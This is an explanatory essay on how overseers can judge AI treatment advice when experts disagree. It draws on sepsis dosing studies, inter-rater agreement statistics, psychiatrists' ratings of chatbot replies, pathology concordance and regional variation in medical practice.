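# How to tell unsafe AI advice from unusual advice when experts disagree

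## Why disagreement among experts makes AI advice hard to judge

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The patient's blood pressure often falls so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Intensive care doctors raise it mainly with fluid through a drip, which refills the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They choose a dose of each and revise it from hour to hour. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much fluid can build up in the lungs and too much vasopressor can strain the heart.

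Researchers have built AI systems that recommend these doses. Before anyone acts on a recommendation, an overseer, which may be a person, panel or institution, has to decide whether it is fit to follow. In sepsis, nobody knows the best doses, and good doctors prescribe very different ones. This makes it hard for the overseer to use the natural test, which is to distrust advice that differs from what good doctors would do for the same patient.

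The main international guideline, Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. Its 69-member panel rated the certainty of the evidence for this as low. If the organs still lack blood afterwards, the panel accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and sets no target volume.

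Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive care doctors assess six simulated patients. Every doctor had the same charts, monitor readings and mannequin, and wrote down an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, the standard vasopressor, before seeing any AI advice. The doses for the same patient varied widely. Recommendations also vary for written cases. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, a substantial number of clinicians recommended no fluid, even at the start. Doctors also disagree about what to aim for. In the international survey *Current use of vasopressors in septic shock*, 68% preferred to guide treatment by blood pressure and 21% by signs of how well the organs were working.

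More guidelines may not resolve disagreement among experts. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) describe sepsis dosing as a problem that still has no clear optimal solution, "at least to the human eye", after decades of research. The qualification matters to them because their group built the AI Clinician, which learned to suggest doses from past patients' records. When no dose is clearly best, a doctor who disagrees with the AI's dose might well have disagreed with a colleague's too.

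### Unusual, unsafe, suboptimal and wrong

People who object to a piece of AI advice tend to use these four words interchangeably, but an overseer needs to distinguish between them.

A recommendation is *unusual* if few or no experts would have given it in the same case. An overseer can check this by asking experts or reading records, without knowing what is good for the patient.

A recommendation is *unsafe* if the expected harm of following it clearly exceeds the expected benefit. "Expected" means averaged over the ways the patient might respond, given what the doctor can know at the time. One outcome can't show whether advice was safe, because a patient may die after sound advice or recover after reckless advice. Harm includes the harm of treating too little, so a dose can be unsafe because it is far too low.

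A recommendation is *suboptimal* if another available option has a better expected balance of benefit and harm. Many of the doses that doctors prescribe every day are probably suboptimal by this measure, since nobody knows the best one. An overseer therefore can't block a recommendation just because it is suboptimal, since the same rule would also block those prescriptions.

A recommendation is *wrong* if it conflicts with an answer that someone can establish. For example, a dose calculated from another patient's weight is wrong. Where no one can establish the answer, the word has no clear use, and an overseer who calls a recommendation wrong usually means one of the other three.

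A doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it would endanger the patient. Festor and colleagues partly separated these two judgments in their experiment. They asked doctors how far they agreed with each AI recommendation and, separately, whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Advice that differs from what experts usually do isn't necessarily unsafe for patients, and usual advice can still harm them. Advice that is both usual and safe is easy to judge. An example is noradrenaline as the first vasopressor for septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure), which the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends over dopamine, an older alternative, with high certainty.

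Advice can also be unusual and unsafe. One simulated patient had raised blood pressure and sepsis from infected, leaking heart valves. Festor and colleagues give a dramatic increase in vasopressor for such a patient as an example of advice to reject, because the drug would make the heart pump against still higher pressure and push more blood back through the leak. The researchers concede that a critic could call their safety labels subjective, because sepsis has no known right dose, and that an extreme dose might suit some patients. But the sister paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports 93% agreement with the labels when the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand. This suggests that doctors who would have prescribed quite different doses could still mostly recognise a dangerous one.

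Advice can be unusual and safe without being better than standard practice. In septic shock, for example, doctors usually give fluid first and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. The systematic review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* finds that the less common practice of starting the vasopressor before the fluid is finished is safe. However, two large randomised trials indicate that adopting this practice for all patients does not improve survival.

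Comparing AI advice with common practice cannot catch advice that is usual but unsafe. In the 2000s, many intensive care units routinely gave patients starch solutions as a fluid. Large trials published in 2012 linked these solutions to kidney failure and, in patients with severe sepsis, to more deaths. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign now recommends against them with high certainty. An overseer who checked AI advice against common practice in 2005 would have approved starch.

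It is much harder to find a current medical practice that fits this box. One candidate is the fixed first dose of fluid for sepsis. According to the review *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, this blanket rule has drawn criticism partly because it does not distinguish patients whose bodies already hold too much fluid, as happens in heart failure. *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock*, a pooled analysis of trials, concludes only that tailoring the fluid to the patient may reduce deaths. The 2026 guideline panel addresses some of the criticism by telling doctors to consider the individual patient. The fixed dose may be suboptimal for many people and unsafe for a few, but nobody has settled that, and it remains the standard advice.

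### The overseer's two errors

An overseer can err by approving harmful advice or by blocking advice that is better than current care. The first error tends to get more attention because harm after an unusual dose prompts an inquiry. If a sepsis patient dies on the usual dose after the overseer blocked a better one that the AI recommended, the death looks the same as other sepsis deaths.

It can be hard to tell whether following unusual AI advice or blocking it would be the mistake. Vasopressin is a second vasopressor that doctors add when noradrenaline is not enough. The OVISS study decided when to add it using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which choices tend to lead to good results. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned strategy favoured adding vasopressin once noradrenaline reached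 about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors in practice had waited until about 0.37. If the system's timing saves lives, blocking it would lead to avoidable deaths. But *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians to reading such studies, advises caution because the estimated benefit was larger than earlier evidence would suggest. In pooled randomised trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and related drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no effect.

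Rejecting all AI advice that departs from usual practice blocks advice that is unusual and harmful, but it also blocks unusual advice that would have helped. Suppose a hospital follows an AI's dose recommendation only when it matches the dose the doctor has already chosen. Every patient then receives the doctor's dose, so the results are the same however good the AI is.

A looser rule would accept any dose within the range that experts prescribe. This would keep some of the benefit of AI advice, because the range in sepsis is wide and an AI might be good at picking the better doses within it. But the rule would still reject every better dose outside the range, and it would accept harmful doses if enough doctors prescribe them.

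Accepting all AI advice is no better than rejecting whatever differs from the doctor's original plan. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex decisions to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw the plain recommendations chose the treatment scored as optimal 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the advice, they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time. The researchers think that even weak advice helped, by prompting the physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, advice can be of some use even to a doctor who rejects it, provided the doctor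 is free to change course. A rule that requires keeping the original plan whenever the AI disagrees would also lose that benefit.

The law may give doctors a reason to reject all unusual AI advice. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that US law protects doctors who follow standard care, which makes it "safest" to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, which quotes them, also reports their complaint that this encourages doctors to minimise the value of AI.

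Later evidence suggests that the pressure is weaker than they feared. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians, a short account of a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting it and rejecting it about equally reasonable. Their ratings may differ from a court's verdict, but they give little support to the idea that refusing unusual advice is legally safer.

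Festor and colleagues, most of them at Imperial College London, argue that because developers build these systems to improve on current care, the systems must sometimes recommend what the clinical team would not have done, possibly with no explanation. They call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The advice is better on average but occasionally worse, and the user cannot tell which it is in a given case. Their answer is that doctors must think critically and filter out the harmful recommendations. This is a lot to ask, since a doctor who could reliably tell better doses from worse ones would hardly need the system. It is more reasonable to ask doctors only to recognise danger, and the 93% agreement on the simulated cases is some reason to think that they can.

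### Oversight without an answer key

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for a general form of this problem, which is how to supervise AI systems reliably when their capabilities may exceed the evaluator's own, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it. Some proposals have AI systems debate or criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is also the position of the doctor at the bedside.

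Most of this research assumes that a correct answer exists and that somebody could identify it. The formal model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is typical. A judge listens to two AI consultants, at least one of them more capable than the judge. Each party's accuracy is the probability that its initial answer matches the correct one, so when the consultants disagree, at least one must be wrong. A best dose may well exist for each sepsis patient, but nobody can look it up, so nobody can calculate the accuracy of the judge, the consultants or the doctors.

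Researchers have a practical reason to treat expert judgment as correct. To find out whether a method of oversight works, they need to know when the overseer got the answer right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing methods on tasks that are hard for laypeople and easy for specialists, with the specialists' evaluation as the truth. This stops working when specialists disagree. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may not. Current methods often break a hard question into smaller ones and assume that a single person can judge each of those clearly and correctly. The paper argues that in hard fuzzy tasks, experts will continue to disagree about some of the smaller questions. Breaking up the question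 still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it.

Computer programs can check a mathematical proof without relying on expert judgment, but they cannot check a dosing recommendation this way. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities were able to certify a 17-million-line proof within a day of its release because several independent programs had checked every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

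An overseer can still assess AI advice when experts don't agree on the best answer. The overseer can start by measuring how much the experts disagree, since a dose outside a narrow range of practice is a stronger warning sign than a dose outside a wide one. The next step is to find out why they disagree, because doctors who weigh a patient's wishes differently call for a different response than doctors who are merely inconsistent. The overseer can then set a limit for what counts as unsafe, one that experts can accept without first agreeing on what is best.

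With a limit in place, the overseer can score an AI system over many cases, even though the graders disagree, and check individual recommendations for warning signs that don't depend on knowing the right answer. Doubtful recommendations go to human reviewers, whose errors also need monitoring. In the Imperial simulation, doctors stopped most of the unsafe recommendations but also 29% of the safe ones. Unusual advice that passes review can then be tested against patient outcomes. Developers can train models on conflicting expert judgements without pretending that the experts agreed, and can use debate and critique to help the judges. The overseer then has to decide how much confidence in the advice all of this justifies.

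## Measuring how much the experts disagree

To measure disagreement, an overseer has to give several experts the same cases. Hospital records are a poor substitute, because two doctors who prescribed different doses were usually treating different patients.

The experts need to work independently, since a junior doctor who has seen a professor's dose may write down a similar one. If they are grading AI recommendations, they should not know which system produced each one. Each expert should also see some cases twice, months apart and without warning. Otherwise the overseer can't tell whether doctors hold different views or would have changed their own answers on another day.

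Doctors can recognise a dangerous dose without agreeing on the best one. An overseer who wants to know about safety should therefore ask experts directly whether the advice is safe, and record their answers separately from what each would have done.

### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it is misleadingly high when both raters give the same answer in nearly every case. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of recommendations at random, without reading them, will agree about 90% of the time.

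*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own rate of saying "unsafe" but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

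Doses and scores are numbers, so a near miss should count for more than a wide one. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance arises when some raters are consistently stricter than others. Residual variance is everything else, such as one rater's reaction to one case. If the ICC for a set of noradrenaline doses is 0.8, the differences between doses mostly reflect the patients, whereas at 0.2 they mostly reflect which doctor was on duty and how that doctor reacted to the case. Leaving rater variance out of the formula gives a "consistency" version of the ICC, which stays high when doctors rank the patients alike, even if some doctors always give more.

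*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters, for categories or scores, and with some ratings missing:

α = 1 − (disagreement within cases / disagreement expected by chance)

The top of the fraction is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same case, and the bottom is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. For scores, disagreement usually means the squared difference between the two.

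Alpha doesn't depend on which reviewer gave which rating, so it can be negative just because one reviewer consistently scores higher than another. Suppose one reviewer scores every reply 4 and another scores every reply 2. Two ratings of the same reply always differ, while two ratings picked at random from all the replies differ only about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, even though the reviewers never ranked any two replies in opposite orders.

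### When unsafe advice is rare

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 AI recommendations. Each marks five as unsafe, and two of those are the same.

| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 2 | 3 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 3 | 92 |

The two reviewers agree on 94 of the 100 recommendations. Each flags 5% as unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 for "unsafe" plus 0.95 × 0.95 for "safe", or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Of the eight recommendations that either reviewer flagged, both flagged two.

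If the reviewers had instead each flagged 50 recommendations and still agreed on 94, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88. The same percent agreement gives a much lower kappa when one answer is rare, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

The low figure is still informative because when one reviewer flags a recommendation, there is only a two in five chance that the other has flagged it too. That should worry an overseer who relies on a single reviewer to catch unsafe advice, and the 94% figure doesn't show it.

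A bigger problem is that kappa here depends on very few cases. It would have been 0.58 if the reviewers had agreed on three flags, and 0.16 if they had agreed on only one. By the usual approximation, the standard error is about 0.25, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 625 recommendations. The test can be smaller if it deliberately includes extra doubtful recommendations and the results are then weighted back to the mix that the AI normally produces.

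Some researchers instead use a prevalence-adjusted coefficient. One of these, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however rare each category is. In the example, it is 0.88. With two categories, though, it is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it gives the overseer no information beyond the 94% agreement.

In *Identifying the risk of exercises, recommended by an artificial intelligence*, Griefahn, Zalpour and Luedtke (2024) studied 944 exercises that a rule-based AI system had recommended to 80 people with muscle and joint problems. Twenty physiotherapists, each with at least five years' experience, marked any exercise that might increase the patient's pain or discomfort. They found nothing risky in 90.5% of their 1,600 verdicts on individual patients. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.017,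 but the Brennan-Prediger coefficient was 0.634. The researchers attribute the gap to the kappa paradox and conclude that the physiotherapists agreed substantially.

That seems too generous, because a coefficient of 0.634 means that two physiotherapists agreed about a patient roughly 82% of the time, and given how rarely they flagged anything, they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. The physiotherapists agreed that most of the exercises were fine, but they barely agreed on which ones weren't. In total, 247 exercises received a flag from at least one physiotherapist, 48 from at least two, and 14 from at least three. If they had placed the same number of flags at random, about 40 exercises would have received two or more and about four would have received three or more.

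The paper also reports that 99.92% of exercises carried no risk. Three physiotherapists flagged 14 exercises, and the percentage appears to come from dividing 14 by the 18,880 individual ratings. Those 14 are 1.5% of the 944 exercises. At least one author is affiliated with the company that sells the system.

Even so, the scattered flags had some relation to the pain patients reported. Patients scored each exercise out of 10 after doing it, with lower scores meaning more pain. "Release" exercises, which loosen muscles, averaged 4.65 if a physiotherapist had flagged them and 5.56 if not. There was no such difference for mobility or strength exercises. So a flag from one expert can be worth a second look even when the other 19 saw no problem.

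### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

The physiotherapists chose between only two answers, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of mental health advice, used a finer scale. The team wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from four chatbots. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

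| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
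| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The researchers adopted conventions that treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to draw conclusions from. For a single psychiatrist, every factor falls well below both thresholds. On boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help, differences between the replies accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

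The psychiatrists differed most over replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), and least over ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues call this a "high-stakes paradox" because experts agreed least where mistakes could be deadliest. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is statistically significant, but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

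The average deviation across all the replies was only about half a point. The ICC can still be very low, because it compares differences between raters with differences between cases. If four capable chatbots write replies of similar quality, small differences of opinion will account for most of the variation in scores. A panel scoring a mixture of excellent and appalling replies might disagree by just as many points and get a much higher ICC.

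Much of the disagreement was systematic, with the psychiatrists differing mostly in how strict they were. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. This is close to the case of the two reviewers with fixed scores, and it explains how alpha could fall below zero. The negative alpha is not evidence that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

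In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and was fairly content with a reply that avoided it. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail because it drove the person away. Expert C stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be wrong for another. Because a chatbot knows so little about its user, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied on boundaries if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

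Jafari and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is a conflict of values, which more training of the raters could not remove. Their interviews partly support this, but the scoring guide may also have contributed to the disagreement. It describes a 2 for boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have scored on whether there was a disclaimer, and A on whether the reply overstepped. If the guide had separated these into two questions, the psychiatrists might have agreed well on both and disagreed only about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

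The harm scores are harder to interpret. In the scoring guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the paper's analysis at one point treats high scores as more harm. One psychiatrist's unusually high harm scores could mean that the replies seemed especially safe or especially dangerous. If the psychiatrists read the scale in different directions, that alone would have lowered their agreement. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm also correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists were probably rating a single impression of risk on both.

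A sample of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that experts may disagree this much, but not how common each outlook is. They judged single replies without seeing how a conversation developed. Each scored every reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same reply a different score a second time.

### How other fields compare

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, tested draft diagnoses for the fifth edition of American psychiatry's main diagnostic manual. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The centres recruited extra patients with rarer conditions and then weighted the results, as described above for rare categories.

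Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, five had a kappa of at least 0.60 and nine fell below 0.40. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only 0.28 for major depression in adults. Some of this disagreement may come from how clinicians record diagnoses. If one clinician lists every condition whose criteria a patient meets, and another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they will agree on PTSD and disagree on depression. Patients may also have told the two clinicians different things, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists all read the same text.

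Results also varied between centres. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. If an overseer had tested clinicians at only one of these centres, their estimate of how much clinicians agree on the diagnosis would have depended heavily on which one.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these numbers either. Regier and colleagues describe a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 as "good", while Jafari and colleagues use a convention for the ICC that calls the same range "fair". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter that predates the trial results, objects to lenient standards for psychiatry. It notes that researchers who measured 0.39 to 0.43 for children's skin lesions had called their own result "poor". An overseer should therefore ask for the figure itself and disregard labels such as "good" or "fair".

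Experts agree more about cells on a slide, at least in clear cases. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave 115 American pathologists 60 biopsies each, with one slide per biopsy. The reference standard, the answer the researchers treated as correct, was the consensus of three specialists. Pathologists matched it in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, which works out to a kappa of about 0.66. They matched it for 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of atypia cases, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous.

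All three specialists had agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before they met to discuss them. Elmore and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do. The 75.3% therefore measures agreement with three respected colleagues, and may not measure accuracy.

The figure also depends on the mix of cases, since the researchers included more difficult cases than clinics normally see. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a later estimate for the usual mix of biopsies, most of which are easy. A panel would confirm 92.3% of all diagnoses made from a single slide, but only about 38% of diagnoses of atypia. Experts judging AI advice could easily show the same pattern, agreeing on most recommendations but much less on the few that matter most.

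Peer review gives an example from outside medicine. In 2014 the organisers of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submitted papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 papers and agreed on the other 123 (74%). But both committees rejected most papers, and more than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

### What a low figure allows an overseer to conclude

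When agreement is low, one expert's verdict on a recommendation is weak evidence. In the Stanford-led study, a reply's score for boundaries depended more on which psychiatrist gave it than on the reply itself.

Adding raters can make the average score more stable. If a single rater's ICC is *r*, the ICC for the average of *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Across all eight factors, a single psychiatrist's ICC was 0.269, so the average of nine similar psychiatrists would have an ICC above 0.75. Passing 0.75 on boundaries would take 32. But if half of those 32 rated like Expert A and half like Expert C, their average would be stable at about 3, a score that neither group thinks is right.

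A low agreement score doesn't show that every option is equally good. Pathologists may disagree about a slide, but the patient's risk of cancer doesn't depend on their opinions. Disagreement among experts also doesn't make an AI's unusual answer safe, since the answer can fall far outside even a wide range of expert opinion.

High agreement among experts doesn't mean they have found the underlying problem. Regier and colleagues note that clinicians can reliably identify a partial sign, such as a fever, without identifying the disease causing it.

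The overseer also shouldn't assume that a figure measured on one AI system holds for another. The psychiatrists' average deviation on boundaries was 0.921 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.758 for Grok-4's. A hospital that switches models would need to measure the disagreement again.

Jafari and colleagues recommend human review for the kinds of cases that experts disagree on most. Elmore and colleagues suggest that a woman diagnosed with atypia may want a second opinion before intensive monitoring or treatment. How much another opinion helps depends on why the experts disagree, which you can't tell from a single coefficient.

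Giving experts the same cases twice can help show how consistent each expert is. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states read the same 60 breast slides twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which gives the interval as six months, reports that pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% for atypia. The atypia figure is barely higher than the 48% agreement with the specialist panel, so much of the disagreement over atypia may come from pathologists who would not reliably repeat their own diagnosis. Expert C seems to have been applying a fixed standard, having given the same boundaries score to 92% of the replies and been able to explain why.

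## Finding out why they disagree

When a pathologist's answers are inconsistent, it helps to ask again and average them. This wouldn't help with a psychiatrist who applies a fixed standard, such as Expert C, because the score would be the same each time. Medical researchers have been looking for the causes of such disagreement for almost a century, starting with decisions about an operation on children.

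### Tonsils in England, New York and Vermont

In the early twentieth century, many doctors believed that an infection in one place could cause disease anywhere in the body. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2021) describes how these doctors removed children's tonsils to treat complaints as varied as rheumatism, bed-wetting and loss of appetite.

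In 1938 the British doctor J. Alison Glover reported that some English school districts removed tonsils about ten times as often as others. He could not explain this by differences in illness or living conditions. His best evidence came from the borough of Hornsey, where a single school health officer decided which children needed the operation. According to the Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care*, a brief from a long-running study of American medical practice, the rate fell to a tenth of its former level within a year after a new officer took over, and stayed low for years. The children can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the difference must have come from the officers' opinions.

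In New York, the American Child Health Association studied 1,000 schoolchildren aged about 11, of whom 61% had already lost their tonsils. School doctors examined the remaining 389 and recommended the operation for 45% of them. Other doctors then examined the children whom the first doctors had passed as healthy, and recommended it for 46%. In a third examination, doctors recommended it for 44% of those still left. In the end, only 65 of the 1,000 children had neither had the operation nor been advised to have it, according to the review *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*.

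If the doctors had shared a fixed idea of what diseased tonsils look like, the second examination would have found very few cases. Instead, they chose a little under half of whichever children they saw, probably because they were comparing the children with one another. Someone who reviews AI advice could do the same, and reject the worst tenth of every batch however good the batch is. An overseer can check for this by occasionally including, unannounced, a batch of recommendations that other reviewers have already approved.

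John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn took up the subject again in Vermont, with records that covered the whole population. *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973) reported wide differences between neighbouring communities in medical resources, services and spending. Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, where 20% of children had lost their tonsils by age 15. According to Mahar's profile of Wennberg, *Braveheart*, they would have gone to school in Stowe, where the figure was 70%, if the family had lived about 100 yards further north.

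Nobody knew which town had the right rate. Wennberg set out to find places that received too little care, but he and Gittelsohn concluded that too much care was just as likely. He later called tonsillectomy a "large-scale, uncontrolled surgical experiment". According to Mahar, he also observed that, in a sample of Californian doctors, paediatricians' children had the operation less often than other doctors' children. Paediatricians were the specialists most sceptical of it, so the doctors seem to have acted on sincere opinions.

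An overseer shouldn't assume that experts follow a guideline just because one exists. Since 1984 surgeons have had explicit criteria for children with severe tonsillitis, such as seven episodes in the previous year, and later trials led to stricter guidelines. But when van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries, they found no evidence that better criteria had reduced the variation in tonsillectomy rates. Gaps of more than tenfold appear only in the earliest studies. This may be a sign of some progress, but it is hard to be sure because the studies cover different countries and many did not adjust for children's ages.

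### Effective, preference-sensitive and supply-sensitive care

Wennberg went on to sort medical care into three classes, because variation has a different meaning in each.

*Effective care* has benefits that far outweigh its risks, so almost every eligible patient should get it. Variation in its use usually means that some patients are missing out. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's examples include screening people with diabetes for early eye disease and giving beta-blockers, which slow the heart, after a heart attack. But trials published in 2024 and 2025 conflicted on whether patients whose hearts still pump normally need beta-blockers. An AI system that departed from this advice in 2007 would have looked unsafe, but it might have been right for some patients.

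*Preference-sensitive care* involves a trade-off that patients should settle according to their own values. Women with early breast cancer survive about equally long whether surgeons remove the whole breast or only the tumour, but the operations differ in many other ways. In 1992–93, 48% of older women with early breast cancer in Elyria, Ohio, had the breast-sparing operation, compared with under 12% in Columbus, Ohio, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Differences in the women's preferences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A journalist who visited Rapid City found that one surgeon performed nearly all the breast cancer operations there and did not offer the breast-sparing one.

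Patients may choose differently once they understand the options. In the early 1990s, clinics in Denver and Seattle gave men with enlarged prostates a decision aid that explained surgery and watchful waiting. The rate of prostate surgery fell by 40%, but did not change at a comparison site in Tacoma. Only a few clinics took part, and the Dartmouth Atlas Project does not describe them as randomly chosen. Still, the result suggests that many earlier operations reflected the surgeon's preference more than the patient's.

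Textbooks give little guidance on decisions such as how often to see a patient with heart failure or when to admit one to hospital, so doctors tend to use whatever capacity they have. Such care is called supply-sensitive. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Supply-sensitive care* compares 306 American regions. The number of hospital beds accounted for 54% of the variation in admissions for conditions that don't need surgery, but only 6% for hip fracture, which nearly always needs a hospital. Sicker regions may also build more hospitals, which would produce some of the same correlation.

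These classes affect what an overseer should compare AI advice with. The natural comparison is the guideline and the trials behind it for effective care, and the patient's wishes for preference-sensitive care. Local practice is a poor guide for supply-sensitive care, because a system trained on data from hospitals with many spare beds will tend to recommend admission more often. Its advice would look normal at those hospitals and odd at a crowded one, although neither group of doctors has evidence for its admission practice.

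Some disagreements don't fit any of the classes. For example, good trials haven't settled how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis, but the answer doesn't depend mainly on what the patient values, and it depends little on the number of beds.

### How much of the variation is unwarranted?

Researchers call variation in medical care *unwarranted* when differences in illness, patients' preferences and evidence don't explain it. In practice, they adjust for the differences they can measure and treat the remaining variation as unwarranted. When they fail to measure one of these differences, medicine looks more arbitrary than it is.

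One reader of Wennberg's 2011 article *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* objected that, where surgeons all follow the same guideline, regional differences in tonsillectomy may simply reflect how much tonsillitis each region has. The Dartmouth Atlas Project had already answered a similar argument about joint and back surgery. The rate of knee replacement in Fort Myers, Florida, was about three times Manhattan's, while the rate in Miami was only 30% higher than Manhattan's. Arthritis and patients' wishes are unlikely to change so sharply between neighbouring medical communities.

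Studying patients who move to another region is a better test. If a patient's use of care changes to match the local level after the move, the cause is probably something about the place, such as its doctors or hospitals, and if it stays the same, the cause is probably something about the patient. Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Gentzkow and Heidi Williams used this test on older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016). They attributed 40–50% of the regional variation in use to the patients, including their health and preferences, and the rest to the places.

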